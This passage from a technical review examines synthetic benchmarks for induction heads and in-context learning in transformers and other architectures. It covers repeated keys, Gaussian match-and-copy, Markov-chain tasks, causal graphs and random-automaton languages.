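A longer cue, as distinct from a longer chain, doesn't need more layers. *Repeat After Me* gives a two-layer construction that matches runs of n tokens and whose width grows in proportion to n. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) likewise shows that two layers can represent induction heads that match any number of preceding tokens.

The main shortcut in the multi-hop task comes from small alphabets, which often put the latest match very close to the current letter. The trained models above used four letters. If the letters are independent, repeating the letter before the current one gives the right one-hop answer 62.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 26 letters, the same rule is right 11% of the time.

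### Keys with more than one value

If the context is A 2 B 5 A 7 and the query is A, the answer could be 2 or 7, depending on which occurrence of A counts. The multi-hop task specifies the latest match. *Zoology* defines multi-query recall as returning the token after an earlier occurrence of the query, without specifying which one. *The Transformer Cookbook* notes that the induction task has several variants, each with a slightly different solution.

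If no training sequence pairs a key with more than one value, models that return the first value, the latest value or an average of the two all have the same training loss. What a trained model does when a key has two values then depends on its architecture and on chance.

Brösamle tested this with 64 keys, each paired with four different values in random order. None of the models had seen a repeated key in training. In latest exact match attention, each position reads only from the most recent earlier position whose key vector has the same signs as its own query vector, so a new value effectively overwrites the old one. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the four values, with the third calculated as the remainder.

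| Model | First value | Second | Third | Latest | Any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest exact match attention | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Standard transformer | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The standard transformer spread its prediction across the values but clearly favoured recent ones. In *Retrievit*, however, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained larger transformers to retrieve the three tokens that follow a two-token query. When the context contained several copies of the query, each with a different continuation, the transformers retrieved each continuation about equally often. Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, retrieved the last one in over 80% of cases when the query came first. The two studies differ in model size and task, so it is hard to say why their transformer results differ,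 but a preference for recent values is evidently not a fixed property of attention.

Repeated keys can easily get into a dataset by accident. If a programmer draws eight keys independently from 25, about a quarter of queries will have more than one matching pair. With 64 keys from 4,096, 1.5% will. Using one vocabulary for both keys and values causes a related problem. In A B C A D E A, the pairs are A B, C A and D E, and the final A is the query, so the right answer is B. A model that finds the latest earlier A and copies the next token will answer D, because that A is a value. To answer B, the model also has to keep track of which tokens are keys.

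The easiest solution is to draw keys without repetition and take values from a separate vocabulary, as Brösamle did for training. However, this excludes keys that recur with different values, which are common in real text. Among the rare repeated pairs that the *Zoology* measure would count, Brösamle found that the first token had appeared with a different continuation between the two occurrences in 16% of cases at distances below 128 tokens, and in 72% at 8,000 to 16,000. To cover such cases, a designer has to state which value is correct, include repeated keys in training, and score them separately.

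## Retrieval among continuous vectors

In a task with discrete tokens, the match is usually an exact repeat. Random continuous vectors practically never repeat by chance, so the designer has to choose what marks the vector to retrieve. The mark can be a property that stays the same in every sequence or a link to the query, but only a link to the query forces a model to match vectors against the query.

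### A fixed mark

Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Layers Provably Solve Single-Location Regression*, defined a task with a fixed mark. Each sequence has L tokens, each a vector of d numbers, and the answer y depends on only one of them, at a random position J:

y = X_J · v* + noise

Here v* is a fixed direction, and a second fixed direction, k*, marks the relevant token. The other tokens' entries are standard normal, while the relevant token's mean lies √(d/2) away from zero along k*. A model can therefore project every token onto k*, pick the one with the largest projection, and read its component along v*.

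In 16 dimensions, the relevant token's projection averages 2.8, while the other tokens' projections have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Marion and colleagues point out that if the relevant token has a variance of one half, all tokens have the same average squared length, so length doesn't help identify the relevant one. With that variance and eight tokens, the largest projection is the relevant token's about 94% of the time.

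A linear model, which gives each position its own fixed weights, still does no better on this task than always predicting zero, because the relevant position keeps changing. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* that standard attention can reach the lowest error possible for any method. It does so because it exponentiates the match scores and then normalises the weights to sum to one. Linear attention, which replaces the exponential with a linear function and drops the normalisation, does not reach that error.

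Single-location regression is a reasonable test of whether a model can select one token and ignore the rest. It doesn't test matching, since a single attention layer that uses the same query vector for every sequence can solve it. Duranthon and colleagues leave learnable query vectors out of their models for this reason.

Removing the shift in the mean doesn't remove the shortcut. In another version of the task, Duranthon and colleagues draw all tokens from one distribution and then choose the relevant one, favouring tokens with a large projection onto k*. The detector still works because k* is the same in every sequence.

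### The Gaussian task

Gaussian Match-and-Copy changes what identifies the match from one sequence to the next. Gonon and colleagues generate each sequence in four steps:

1. Draw T context tokens e₁, …, e_T independently. Each has d coordinates from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so its length is about one.
2. Choose the position m of the match at random from 1 to T − 1.
3. Form the query e = ρe_m + √(1 − ρ²) ξ, where ξ is a new random vector with the same distribution as the tokens.
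4. Form the target v = We_{m+1} + ε, where W is a matrix that stays fixed for the whole task and ε is noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The general definition allows any matrix in place of the number ρ. The experiments use correlations of 0.83, 0.69 and 0.59, expressed in the paper as 1/c² with c = 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3.

Taken alone, the query and every context token have the same distribution, so a model can't identify the match by examining each token separately. The model must store W in its weights, but storing W doesn't help it find m.

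The score is the mean squared error per output coordinate. Each target coordinate has a variance of about 1, plus 0.01 from the noise, so always predicting zero scores about 1.01 and perfect retrieval scores 0.01. A model that can't find the match can still do slightly better than predicting zero. Seven of the eight context tokens could be the one that follows the match, and outputting W times the average of those seven gives an error of 0.87.

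### How dimension and length change the difficulty

Suppose the match is exact (ρ = 1), with 16 dimensions and eight tokens. The query's dot product with its match is the query's squared length, which is about 1. The query's dot product with a distractor is a sum of 16 products of independent numbers. Each product has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/16, so the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation √16/16 = 0.25. The largest dot product among the six distractors is typically about 0.3, so picking the token with the largest dot product almost always finds the match.

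Adding dimensions makes the distractors easier to reject, because the standard deviation of their overlaps is 1/√d, or 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions. Adding tokens leaves the standard deviation unchanged but makes a large overlap more likely. With 1,024 tokens in 16 dimensions, the largest distractor overlap is typically about 0.8, close to that of the match. This maximum grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of tokens, so a modest increase in dimension makes up for a much longer context.

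Distractors can also collectively draw much of the attention away from the match. If a head weights each token by the exponential of ten times its overlap with the query, then with eight tokens in 16 dimensions, about 99% of the weight falls on the match. With 1,024 tokens, the match gets only about half the weight in 16 dimensions, but about 95% in 1,024 dimensions.

Weaker correlation makes some sequences impossible to solve reliably. With eight tokens in 16 dimensions, a distractor fits the query better than the true match in about 0.2% of sequences when ρ = 0.83 and in more than 10% when ρ = 0.59. Even an ideal model would have an error well above 0.01 at ρ = 0.59, so a designer should calculate the best possible score for each setting before treating 0.01 as the standard.

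### How transformers solve it

Gonon and colleagues trained a two-layer Llama 3-style transformer, with nine heads per layer, on eight tokens in 16 dimensions with a correlation of 0.69. Besides the previous-token and induction scores, they measured how much attention the query puts on the token after the match, which starts at about 1/8. At step 120, before the loss dropped, no head stood out on any measure. By step 200, after the drop, first-layer heads had high previous-token scores, and second-layer heads had high scores on both induction measures.

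They then varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and raised the context length and the dimension to up to 1,024. They also tried the GPT-2 design, learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, and batches of 32 to 1,024 sequences. Weaker correlations and more tokens per dimension made the transition later and more gradual. Some training settings failed altogether, but whenever a model solved the task, its head scores rose as its loss fell.

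The circuit therefore appears consistently in models that succeed. Matching curves alone don't prove that these heads produce the low loss, but the failure of one-layer models makes it likely.

Gonon and colleagues also tested whether the circuit works on other data. They trained a smaller two-layer model on the Gaussian task, then replaced its input and output layers and trained only the new ones on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters with random labels and then repeated one of them as the query. The model reached 90% accuracy on new characters with at most a third of the training compute that a model trained from scratch needed. It later reached 99%, which the model trained from scratch did not reach within the 4,000 training steps.

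So the frozen layers can evidently match and copy vectors that aren't Gaussian. But the new task is easy. The query is an exact copy and there are only two candidates, so choosing a context label at random scores 50%. A further control would be to freeze an untrained network and train only its input and output layers, to see how much of the matching those layers could learn by themselves.

### Comparison with models without attention

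Gonon and colleagues compared the two transformer designs with four models without attention. The GRU is a recurrent network similar to the LSTM, S4 is an early state-space model, and H3 and Hyena were built with associative recall in mind. All six used similar compute per prediction. The setting was among the easiest, with eight tokens, 16 dimensions and a correlation of 0.83. The transformers trained for 2,000 steps, and the errors for the other models come from runs of 20,000 steps.

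| Model | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 | 2.47 | About 0.01 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 2.66 | About 0.01 |
| S4 | 8 | 2.77 | About 0.05 |
| H3 | 6 | 3.04 | Above 0.1 |
| Hyena | 5 | 3.10 | Above 0.1 |
| GRU | 10 | 2.60 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The paper's main text reports 30 times as many steps for the extra training, but the appendix shows ten times as many. The figure of 30 seems to come from a different comparison, in which S4 needed over 12,000 steps to reach an error of 0.05 and Llama 3 needed fewer than 400.

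The models without attention learned to retrieve, though imprecisely. All of them had errors far below the 0.87 achievable without matching, and S4's error, after subtracting the noise, was only about 4% of the target's variance. The paper describes these models as failing the task, which is true if success means reaching the noise level.

The difference probably comes from the difficulty of comparing the query with the contents of the GRU's state, or of learning to do so. Lack of memory can't easily explain it, because eight tokens in 16 dimensions amount to 128 numbers and each GRU layer has a state of 208. The Gaussian task therefore complements recall tasks with thousands of pairs, where the size of the state can limit performance.

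Training choices could also account for part of the gap. Gonon and colleagues trained every model with a learning rate of 0.001, which they had chosen in experiments with transformers. They did try deeper and wider versions of the other models, but none caught up. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that badly chosen learning rates had exaggerated a similar gap in associative recall, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

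The comparison also has no results for newer architectures, including Mamba and its successors Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, gated DeltaNet, the recurrent model RWKV-7, and hybrids such as Jamba, which combine attention with state-space layers. This omission matters because Mamba's updates depend on the input, whereas S4's do not, and in *Zoology* a similar change to convolutions made recall much easier. More recent work covers such models, including *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), on why retrieval breaks in Mamba, and *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026).

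### The max-margin theorem

To analyse training mathematically, Gonon and colleagues reduce the problem to learning one matrix. The match and the copy are exact, and the model has a perfect previous-token head and a correct copying step built in. It only has to learn a matrix A that scores each context token e_t against the query e as e_t · Ae. The model turns these scores into attention weights, applies each token's weight to the token that follows it, and outputs the weighted average.

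For the match at position m and a distractor at position t, the margin is

(e_m − e_t) · Ae

If every margin is positive, the match gets the highest score. Doubling A then doubles every margin and puts more attention on the right position. The output becomes exact only in the limit, so the loss can keep falling as A grows. But many matrices make every margin positive, and it isn't obvious which of them training will tend to produce.

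If a training run meets the theorem's conditions, the direction of A approaches that of the max-margin solution, the smallest matrix for which every margin is at least 1. The size of A grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling its size requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 100 to 10,000. Attention therefore becomes almost perfectly selective only after many steps.

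One condition is that the target must lie outside the convex hull of the distractors' successors, the set of all their weighted averages. Suppose the tokens are single numbers, the target is 2, and two distractors are followed by 1 and 3. Putting half the attention on each gives exactly 2 with no attention on the right position. Squared error depends only on the output, so it is zero for this solution, just as it is for correct retrieval. The weights also don't need to keep growing, because a finite matrix may already give zero loss.

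Such coincidences have probability zero when the dimension is at least T − 1, as with eight tokens in 16 dimensions. Gonon and colleagues also prove that, for a target outside the hull, the length of the output error is at least the target's distance from the hull times the share of attention on wrong positions. A small error therefore guarantees accurate attention only if the target is far enough from the hull. The problem is most serious for small training sets, because one matrix is unlikely to produce the right coincidence in every sequence when there are many varied ones.

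Scoring the attention weights directly with cross-entropy would exclude these solutions, but Gonon and colleagues chose squared error partly because it also works for models without attention weights.

The other conditions limit the theorem more. It assumes that the loss goes to zero and that certain interactions between distractors stabilize, so it doesn't prove that training succeeds. It also requires that, in each sequence, the differences between the distractors' successors and the target all have positive dot products with one another. In 16 dimensions, a given pair of differences violates this condition about 2% of the time. A training set of 512 sequences of eight tokens, the size of a single batch in the main experiments, would almost certainly contain violations.

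Gonon and colleagues checked the conditions in one run with eight training sequences of four tokens in 16 dimensions. In that run, the matrix aligned closely with the max-margin solution and grew at the predicted rate. In other settings, the cosine similarity generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95, and they couldn't tell whether those runs were converging slowly or moving toward a different solution. The theorem is best read as an explanation of how attention can become selective, but it is weak evidence about what training usually does.

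### The minimal item–label task

Because the max-margin analysis starts with a finished previous-token head, it can't explain how the two heads form together. Muşat and colleagues study this by giving the model N random item-label pairs, followed by one of the items as the query. The model has to output that item's label.

Items, labels and position vectors are new in every sequence. A label's position vector is its item's position vector with the two halves swapped, and this fixed relation lets the model learn which item belongs to which label. The model has two heads and stores each head's output beside the earlier information instead of adding it to that information.

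For vectors of D numbers, the model has 28D² parameters, or 28,672 when D = 32. Muşat and colleagues prove that training can move them in only 19 independent ways. In their proof, rotating all the items, labels or positions leaves the data distribution unchanged, so by symmetry the average gradient can't favour any particular direction. Most blocks of the weight matrices must therefore stay at zero or at multiples of the identity matrix. The blocks that compare positions can also contain the fixed swap between items and labels.

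In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the query attend to the label that has retrieved the same item.
- γ makes the model output the label it has found.

Together they form the two-head circuit. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and fixed the rest at zero, the circuit emerged in almost the same way but slightly faster. They also trained a more standard two-layer attention-only transformer on a version with discrete tokens, and its weights had a similarly simple structure.

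With three parameters, it is possible to write down the whole loss. If all vectors have length one and are at right angles to one another, and the query always matches the last pair, the loss is

1 − 2γs/(s + 2N − 1) + γ²(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)²

where s = exp(βe^α/(e^α + 2N − 2)). The fraction s/(s + 2N − 1) is the share of the query's attention that falls on the right label. The fraction inside the exponential is the share of that label's attention that falls on its own item.

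At the start, all three parameters are zero and attention is uniform. The average of everything in the context contains a little of the right label, so the model first learns to output this average. With eight pairs, this lowers the loss only from 1 to about 0.94, which is why the loss seems to stay flat. To put 90% of the query's attention on the right label, β would have to be about 74 if α stayed at zero, but only about 5.4 if α were 5.

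Muşat and colleagues prove that γ passes one half first, followed by β and then α. For a large number of pairs N, the time for γ grows in proportion to N, and the times for β and α grow in proportion to N². The quadratic growth arises because β initially receives a very weak signal. An untrained first layer gives each label only about 1/(2N) of its own item, and the right label gets only about 1/(2N) of the query's attention, so the product of these shares shrinks as 1/N². Measured emergence times followed the same quadratic trend.

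In comparisons across tasks with different context lengths, a model that shows no induction head after a fixed number of steps on long sequences may just need more training.

### What the simplifications cost

Gonon and colleagues build in the previous-token head for their theorem, which removes much of what makes the circuit slow to form. With a perfect first head, s in the formula above becomes exp(β), so the initial gradient for β shrinks only as 1/N, and the remaining parameters emerge in time proportional to N instead of N². A theory with a frozen first head can therefore explain how the later head selects its match, but not how long the complete circuit takes to form.

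The effect on the finished circuit may be smaller. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) compares fully trained transformers with a construction whose first layer has frozen copying heads, using sequences where the next token depends on the tokens just before it. The first layers all ended up with the same sharp attention to particular earlier positions.

Starting the weights at zero makes the 19-parameter proof possible, but it removes random variation. Muşat and colleagues also assume that every gradient is an average over the whole data distribution, so runs with the same settings are identical. The theory therefore can't predict how often an unlucky start delays the circuit's formation, or which of several heads takes on which role. The theory also depends on merging the query and key matrices into one. If they were separate and both started at zero, neither would receive any gradient,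 and attention would never learn.

Isotropic data, which look the same after any rotation, have no frequent tokens, no clusters of similar items, and no special direction like k* in single-location regression. This symmetry reduces the problem to 19 parameters but also rules out many of the shortcuts that a model might learn first. The theory therefore explains little about what determines whether a model learns a shortcut or match-and-copy.

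The quadratic result also requires all the vectors to be at right angles to each other, which takes at least 2N dimensions. Distractors then have zero overlap with the query, whereas in the 16-dimensional Gaussian example the overlaps have a standard deviation of 0.25. With fewer dimensions, interference between tokens could also change the time, and the formula doesn't include that interference.

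## Markov chains and formal languages

In the recall tasks so far, one item in the context usually determines the answer. But in ordinary text, a word can have several continuations, and a good prediction reflects how often each has followed it. The tasks below test whether a model can estimate such statistics from the sequence itself.

### Trigger tokens

The trigger sequences in *Birth of a Transformer* mix two kinds of bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens). A model can store the ordinary bigrams, which come from Shakespeare, but it can learn which output follows each trigger only from the context. One-layer models predicted about 55% of the repeated outputs correctly, while two-layer models predicted at least 95%.

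*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) uses "Avada" and "Kedavra" as an everyday example of a trigger and its output. The example is a little misleading because the pair is the same in every text, so a model can memorise it. The first name and surname of a character in an unfamiliar story would be a better example.

The simplified model in *Birth of a Transformer* suggests why fixed triggers produce an induction head that works only on those triggers. The head's matching matrix is a sum of associations, one for each trigger. The association for "a" links a current token "a" to positions whose previous token was "a". If only "a" and "t" serve as triggers, two associations are enough, and training doesn't reward storing any for the other 63 characters. Gonon and colleagues call a circuit with this limitation conditional. A designer can detect it by testing with triggers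 not used in training.

When the triggers change with each sequence, the head also responds to repeated characters that aren't triggers, so the model has to decide when to rely on it. Suppose one character in ten is a trigger, outputs are uniform, and "t" has appeared once. If it was followed by "h", and "h" normally follows "t" 30% of the time, the chance that "t" is a trigger is only 0.6%. If it was followed by a character that normally follows "t" once in 10,000 times, the chance is about 94%. Even an ideal predictor makes mistakes between these extremes. If the character that followed "t" normally does so 5% of the time, the chance that "t" is a trigger is only 3%, so the best guess is still "h", which is wrong if "t" is a trigger. Some of the missing 5% in accuracy may therefore come from the task rather than a faulty head.

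Models trained on outputs with the usual bigram frequencies were less accurate on other outputs, while models trained on uniform outputs did well on both kinds.

### A new chain for every sequence

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the stored bigrams. Its sequences come from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. A transition matrix lists these probabilities, with one row for each current token. Every sequence has a new matrix, and all possible rows are equally likely, so memorising a particular chain doesn't help.

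Because the designer knows how the matrices arise, there is a simple formula for what is, apart from a negligible correction for the first token, the best possible prediction. If there are k different tokens, the current token i has had N successors so far, and c of them were j, then

P(j comes next) = (c + 1) / (N + k)

For example, take a chain with two tokens. After A, the next token is A with probability 0.6, and after B it is A with probability 0.9. Suppose the context is

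A A B A A A B A B A A B

A makes up 8 of the 12 tokens, so the token frequencies give it a probability of 0.67. B appears three times before the final position, each time followed by A, so the transition counts give A a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.80. The true probability is 0.9.

In a long sequence from this chain, A makes up 69% of the tokens. Predicting from this frequency alone lowers the average loss by 0.076 nats compared with a uniform guess, and using the transition probabilities lowers it by a further 0.051. A model that takes the shortcut of learning only token frequencies therefore gets 60% of the possible improvement.

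Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on sequences of 100 tokens, mostly with two or three different tokens, and compared the models' predictions with each strategy during training. At first, the models gave every token the same probability. They soon switched to predicting from token frequencies, then improved very little for a long time. Then the loss fell rapidly to near the optimum, and the predictions matched those based on transition counts. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token, and the second attended to all the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. One-layer models never did noticeably better than predicting from token frequencies, even with eight times as much training.

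### Removing the frequency shortcut

In a doubly stochastic matrix, the columns as well as the rows add up to one. All tokens are then equally common in the long run, so their frequencies carry no information about what comes next. With two tokens, this means that switching from A to B is as likely as switching from B to A. Let the probability of switching be 0.8 and the context be

A B A B B A B A B A A B

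A and B each appear six times, so the token frequencies give A a probability of 0.5. Four of the five tokens that follow a B are A, so the transition counts give A a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 0.71.

Edelman and colleagues trained models on a range of two-token distributions, from ones where token frequencies were nearly sufficient for the best prediction to ones where they were nearly useless. They then tested all the models on the original distribution. The models trained where frequencies were nearly useless learned much faster and had no long plateau, so the frequency shortcut seems to delay the circuit's formation. The chains used to train those models were only approximately doubly stochastic, since the two switching probabilities could differ by up to 0.2.

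Learning may also be faster because the control, besides removing the shortcut, more than doubles the benefit of learning transitions. Averaged over all the two-token chains in the original task, token frequencies lower the loss by about 0.13 nats in long sequences, and transition probabilities lower it by only another 0.08. If the chains are exactly doubly stochastic and all switching probabilities are equally likely, transition probabilities lower it by 0.19 nats. A cleaner comparison would use doubly stochastic chains with switching probabilities closer to one half, so that transition probabilities still lower the loss by 0.08 nats.

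Still, a calculation by Edelman and colleagues supports the idea that the shortcut interferes with learning. In a simplified model trained on ordinary two-token chains, the first training step mainly pushes the first layer to attend to the current position instead of the previous one. Attending to the current position produces the frequency strategy while the second layer's attention is still nearly uniform. On doubly stochastic chains, the push toward the current position disappears.

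With only two tokens, exactly doubly stochastic chains also let the model solve the task by counting how often the token changes, without checking which token it is on. In the example, 9 of the 11 steps are changes, which gives a probability of (9 + 1)/(11 + 2) = 0.77, closer to the true 0.8 than the 0.71 above. With three tokens, a doubly stochastic matrix has four free numbers, so counting changes no longer works in general. Doubly stochastic chains also make a useful test set for models trained on ordinary chains, because a model that relies on token frequencies will do no better than a uniform guess.

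### Longer histories

Edelman and colleagues also made the next token depend on the two before it. Models with three heads per layer started with uniform predictions, then used the frequencies of single tokens, then pairs, and finally triples. Models with one head per layer never did better than pairs. But *What One Cannot, Two Can* cites a proof that three layers with one head each can represent the right predictor however many preceding tokens the next one depends on, so having one head per layer doesn't by itself explain the failure.

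Long histories rarely repeat exactly. A vocabulary of ten tokens has 100 possible pairs, so each pair appears about twice on average in a sequence of 200 tokens. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* shows that an induction head can also use partial matches, with weights that grow exponentially with the number of matching tokens. Suppose the context ends in A B, and each matching token multiplies a position's weight by 7. One earlier A B, followed by C, has a weight of 49. Ten earlier positions match only the B, and each is followed by D, so their weights add up to 70. The head therefore favours D, even though C followed the only exact match.

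This is a mistake if the designer draws the matrix with independent probabilities for each history, because what followed other histories is then irrelevant. The best predictor again has a simple counting formula in this case. If histories that end in the same token have similar probabilities, partial matches are useful evidence, but the best predictor no longer has a simple formula. Trained transformers adapted to both cases. When the sequence started with a special token, they attended to it to add a constant to every count, like the 1 in the formula above.

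### A fixed set of chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) generate all training sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, so a model can store the chains in its weights. The model can then predict by retrieval, weighting each stored chain by how well it fits the context and averaging their predictions, or by inference, using only the context. Either approach can rely on token frequencies or on transitions between tokens, which gives four strategies.

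The two chains in the examples above can show the difference. Suppose they are the only training chains and are equally common, and the context is the first one, A A B A A A B A B A A B. The four strategies then give these probabilities that A comes next:

| Strategy | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Inference from frequencies | 0.67 |
| Inference from transitions | 0.80 |
| Retrieval by frequencies | 0.87 |
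| Retrieval by transitions | 0.89 |

Retrieval gets closer to the true probability of 0.9 because a stored chain generated the sequence. But in a new chain where B usually follows B, retrieval would fail badly, because both stored chains give A a probability of at least 0.8 after B.

Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the strategies apart. The first shuffles the context, which leaves the token frequencies unchanged but destroys the transitions. If the model's predictions change a lot, it was using transitions. The second gives the model a sequence from a new chain and compares the transition matrix implied by its predictions with the training chains and with an equally large set of random chains. If the model uses retrieval, this matrix will be closer to the training chains.

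Two-layer transformers trained on chains with ten tokens learned inference when task diversity was high and retrieval when it was low. With enough training, they came to use transitions. Performance on new chains improved abruptly at about 64 training chains. Around this level of diversity, however, the models first learned to infer from transitions and then slowly moved to retrieval by transitions, which has a lower loss on the training chains, so their error on new chains rose again. A designer who checks only the loss on training chains would miss this change.

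Park and colleagues also found some evidence inside the models. They could reconstruct the training matrices from neurons in the feed-forward layers after the models had returned to retrieval, but not while the models were using inference. They also fitted a weighted average of the four strategies to each model's predictions on training chains. The fitted average matched those predictions almost perfectly and predicted how performance on new chains would change. This doesn't prove that the models compute four separate predictions, since the fit uses only their outputs.

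The diversity needed for inference depends on the model and the data. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains, presumably because it could memorise them more easily. With only two different tokens, even 2,048 chains weren't enough. Such a chain has just two free probabilities, so almost any new chain closely resembles one of the 2,048, and retrieval should work nearly as well as inference.

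### Changing the test distribution

A model that infers transitions from the context can still depend on its training distribution. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained models on chains with 30 tokens and a parameter α of 0.1. The lower α is, the more each token's probability is concentrated on a few successors. The best prediction becomes

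P(j comes next) = (c + α) / (N + kα)

Suppose the current token has appeared seven times before, always followed by the same token. The chance that this token follows again is 7.1/10, or 71%, with α = 0.1, and 8/37, or 22%, with α = 1.

When Lepage and colleagues raised α at test time, the standard model's error grew considerably. Its error would also grow if it counted transitions correctly but kept adding 0.1 to every count. The counting formula they used for comparison had the correct α, which the model could only estimate from the context. A larger error under a new α is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned to count.

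A different kind of test changes the number of tokens. The standard model did worse on chains with fewer than 30 tokens, and couldn't process chains with more because it had no vectors for the extra tokens. Lepage and colleagues then gave each token a new random vector in every sequence, with all the vectors at right angles. Models trained this way did only slightly worse than the counting formula, even with more than twice as many tokens as in training. They were also less sensitive to α. They needed more layers and training, but the larger configuration didn't help the standard model.

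Random relabelling was enough to prevent memorisation even with a single training chain. Randomly permuting the 30 tokens in each sequence turns one matrix into up to 30! versions, or about 10³². Models trained this way did about as well on new chains as models that saw a new matrix in every sequence.

### Causal graphs

In an ordinary Markov chain, each token depends on the one just before it. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) instead lets each token depend on a token at any one earlier position, called its parent. The parent positions are the same in every sequence, but each sequence has a new transition matrix, so the model has to store the positions in its weights and estimate the transitions from the context.

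In their example, position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. A random token then fills position 6, and the model has to predict what would follow it. Suppose the sequence is

A B B A C B

The relevant transitions are A→B (twice), B→A and B→C, so A and C are equally supported after B. A model that used adjacent tokens in the first five positions would instead get B→B and B→A, and would split its prediction between A and B.

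The task is an ordinary Markov chain if each token's parent is the token just before it, and it resembles associative recall if each value's parent is its key. In two-layer transformers trained on various graphs, the first layer learned to attend from each position to its parent, and the second matched the parents' tokens with the current token.

Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer learns which earlier position is each position's parent in the graph, provided no position has more than one. Each further step through the graph can only lose information about an earlier token, so a position shares more information with its parent than with more distant ancestors. The first layer's gradient reflects this shared information, so it is largest at the parent. When positions had several parents, the transformers needed several attention heads.

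*Selective Induction Heads* (2025) removes the fixed structure, so the model has to select the right one from the context.

### Languages from random automata

The right prediction can also depend on more than a fixed number of earlier tokens. In a finite automaton, each state allows certain symbols, and each symbol leads to another state. The same two symbols can lead to different states, depending on what came before them. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) generates a random automaton with 4 to 12 states and up to 18 symbols, then shows the model 10 to 20 strings from it. Each state allows one to four symbols, all equally likely. The test automata don't appear in training.

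Akyürek and colleagues compared ten architectures on this benchmark, RegBench. Transformers did clearly better than recurrent and convolutional models, although their scores on associative recall were nearly the same. With little training data, most of the other models did worse than a method that counts which symbols followed earlier occurrences of the last few symbols. No architecture did well with a single layer.

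The transformers seem to have relied mainly on counts rather than working out the automaton's states. In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, two early heads attended to the previous token, so each position could collect information about the two symbols before it. A head in the fifth layer then found earlier copies of the last two symbols and attended to whatever had followed them, even when the automaton had been in a different state. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head.

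The transformer's predictions also suggest that it relies on n-gram statistics. Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Over the first 100 tokens, a 12-layer transformer's predictions were on average 0.36 from the true distribution, but only 0.16 from those of a small network whose only inputs were overall symbol frequencies and how often each symbol had followed the last one or two. However, a classifier could identify whether two positions had the same state more accurately from a transformer's internal activations than from those of other models. The transformer may therefore have had some information about states that the n-gram account leaves out.

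As a further check, they added fixed n-gram heads to two models without standard attention, RetNet and GLA. In the table, a prediction counts as accurate if the automaton allows it, even if other symbols are equally likely.

| Model | Distance from the true distribution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.392 | 80.0% |
| RetNet with heads that match one token | 0.310 | 81.4% |
| RetNet with heads that match one and two tokens | 0.229 | 92.5% |
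| GLA | 0.624 | 52.6% |
| GLA with heads that match one token | 0.302 | 81.9% |
| GLA with heads that match one and two tokens | 0.211 | 92.9% |
| Transformer | 0.203 | 92.6% |

Matching two tokens thus nearly closed the gap with the transformer. Adding heads that match up to three tokens also helped on real text, lowering the perplexity of language models with 340 million parameters by 4.2% for RetNet, 2.6% for GLA and 6.7% for a transformer. The transformer benefited from having such heads built in even though it could already learn them.

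### Scores without a single correct match

The main advantage of Markov chains as a benchmark is that the designer can calculate the probabilities each strategy would give. In the first example, token frequencies and transition counts both make A the most likely next token, so the two strategies have the same accuracy, but they give A different probabilities, 0.67 and 0.80. For ordinary chains, the designer can also measure how close the model is to the best possible prediction. This isn't true of RegBench, because nobody knows an efficient way to calculate the best prediction.

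But attention scores are harder to interpret than in recall tasks. In the same example, three earlier Bs count equally. If the sequence begins with a start token, a head could produce the best prediction by putting 20% of its attention on each of the three As that followed a B, and 40% on the start token. The start token's 40% would be split equally between A and B, which gives A the correct probability of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. A score that counts only attention to the most recent match would be 0.2, even though the head's prediction is correct.

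Summing attention over all matches helps, but it raises the baseline. In a long sequence with two equally common tokens, about half of all positions follow a copy of the current token, so a head with uniform attention scores about 0.5. With 30 equally common tokens, it would score about 0.03.

The previous-token score can also mislead. In the causal graph above, only position 2 has the position just before it as its parent. A first-layer head that always attends to the parent would therefore score low on this measure, even though it serves the same function as a previous-token head in an ordinary chain. The designer has to measure attention to the parents instead.

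## Few-shot classification with labels that can be memorised

Most of the tasks so far use new answers for every sequence so that a model cannot memorise them. Few-shot classification with fixed labels deliberately allows memorisation. A model can answer a training query by matching it to an example in the context or by recalling the label from its weights, and separate tests then show which strategy it has learned.

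### The Omniglot sequences

Chan and colleagues built the best-known version of this task in 2022 from the 1,623 handwritten characters in Omniglot, each drawn by 20 people. Each character is a class and keeps the same label throughout training. Each sequence contains eight images, each followed by its label, and then a query image whose label the model has to predict.

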